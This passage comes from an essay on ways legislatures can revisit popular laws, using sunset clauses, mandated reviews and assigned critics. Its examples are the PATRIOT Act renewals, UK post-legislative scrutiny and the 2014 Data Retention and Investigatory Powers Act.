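A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit new problems, because legislators can act on early information and vote again when they know more.

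The USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance powers six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Congress set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The House passed the act by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Russ Feingold, who had opposed in committee the 1996 bill on child abuse images, cast the Senate's only no vote.

At the first deadline, in December 2005, senators blocked a renewal bill, and the version that passed in March 2006 added some ways to challenge secret orders. But Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It extended the other two in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it at the next deadline, in June 2015. In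 March 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and the remaining provisions expired.

The deadlines gave critics a moment of leverage but no information. The 2010 and 2011 renewals changed little, and the 2015 renewal was different because of the leak. Britain had an even longer run of routine renewals. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Ministers had to ask Parliament to renew it regularly, and versions of it remained law for a quarter of a century.

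On a valence issue, renewal votes would probably be as lopsided as the first vote. The PATRIOT Act's expired provisions show another danger, since they lapsed because Congress deadlocked, not because it had judged them bad. If the whole TAKE IT DOWN Act had an expiry date, an unrelated dispute could end a criminal ban that almost everyone supports. An expiry date for its removal rule alone would carry less risk and force a vote on the part that people dispute.

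### Mandated reviews

A review duty requires someone to report on a law while it stays in force. The 2006 renewal of the PATRIOT Act required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The first audit, published in 2007, found that about a fifth of the case files it sampled contained possible violations the FBI had not reported. The FBI then tightened its procedures. Its power to issue the letters had no expiry date, so the audit covered a power that the deadlines had missed. The audit worked partly because the inspector general could see secret files and had a precise question to answer, whereas FOSTA's review covered only damages and restitution.

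Britain has tried to make reviews routine. Since 2008, government departments have been supposed to send Parliament a memorandum on how each significant Act has worked, three to five years after it passes. Committees can then hold an inquiry, a practice known as post-legislative scrutiny. The political scientist Thomas Caygill has found that practice falls well short of this promise, with committees formally reviewing only a small share of Acts.

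Some inquiries have been thorough. In 2014 a House of Lords committee concluded that the rules on detaining people who lack mental capacity, for example in care homes, were not fit for purpose. In 2019 Parliament passed a law to replace them, but in 2023 the government postponed the replacement.

Popular laws seem harder to undo. The Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which banned certain breeds after a series of much-publicised attacks, passed the House of Commons in a day. In 2018 a Commons committee found the evidence for banning dogs by breed weak and asked for an independent review. The government kept the bans. A minister who lifted one would have been blamed for the next attack. In 2023, after more deaths, the government banned another type, the XL Bully.

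### Assigned critics

If no member wants to oppose a popular bill, a legislature could assign someone to argue against it. Experiments on small groups partly support this idea. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students solve a management case. Groups with a devil's advocate, a member told to attack the proposal, made better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus. Members of the consensus groups were happier with the process, which may help explain why people seldom choose to appoint a devil's advocate.

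Sincere critics seem to work better than people assigned to play the critic. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that sincere dissent prompted more original thinking than role-played dissent. In a 2002 study of how groups look for information before a decision, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement did more than staged disagreement to stop people from seeking only support for their first choice. The participants were students with nothing at stake, however, and legislators under public pressure might dismiss an official critic even more easily. California's committee staff already do much of an official critic's job, and legislators can ignore them.

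In 2014 Britain passed a surveillance law that combined an assigned critic with a review and an expiry date. A European court had struck down the rules requiring phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The government, with the main opposition party's support, put a replacement through Parliament in four days, and only a few dozen members of the Commons voted against it. But the replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, was to expire at the end of 2016. It also ordered a review of surveillance powers by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer with access to secret material whose regular job is to criticise such laws. The reviewer, David Anderson, recommended in 2015 that judges approve warrants. Three parliamentary committees then examined a draft of the permanent law, the Investigatory Powers Act. It passed a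 month before the deadline and required a judge's approval for the most intrusive warrants, though it also gave the authorities some new powers. Civil liberties groups still thought it far too sweeping, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the government to amend part of it.
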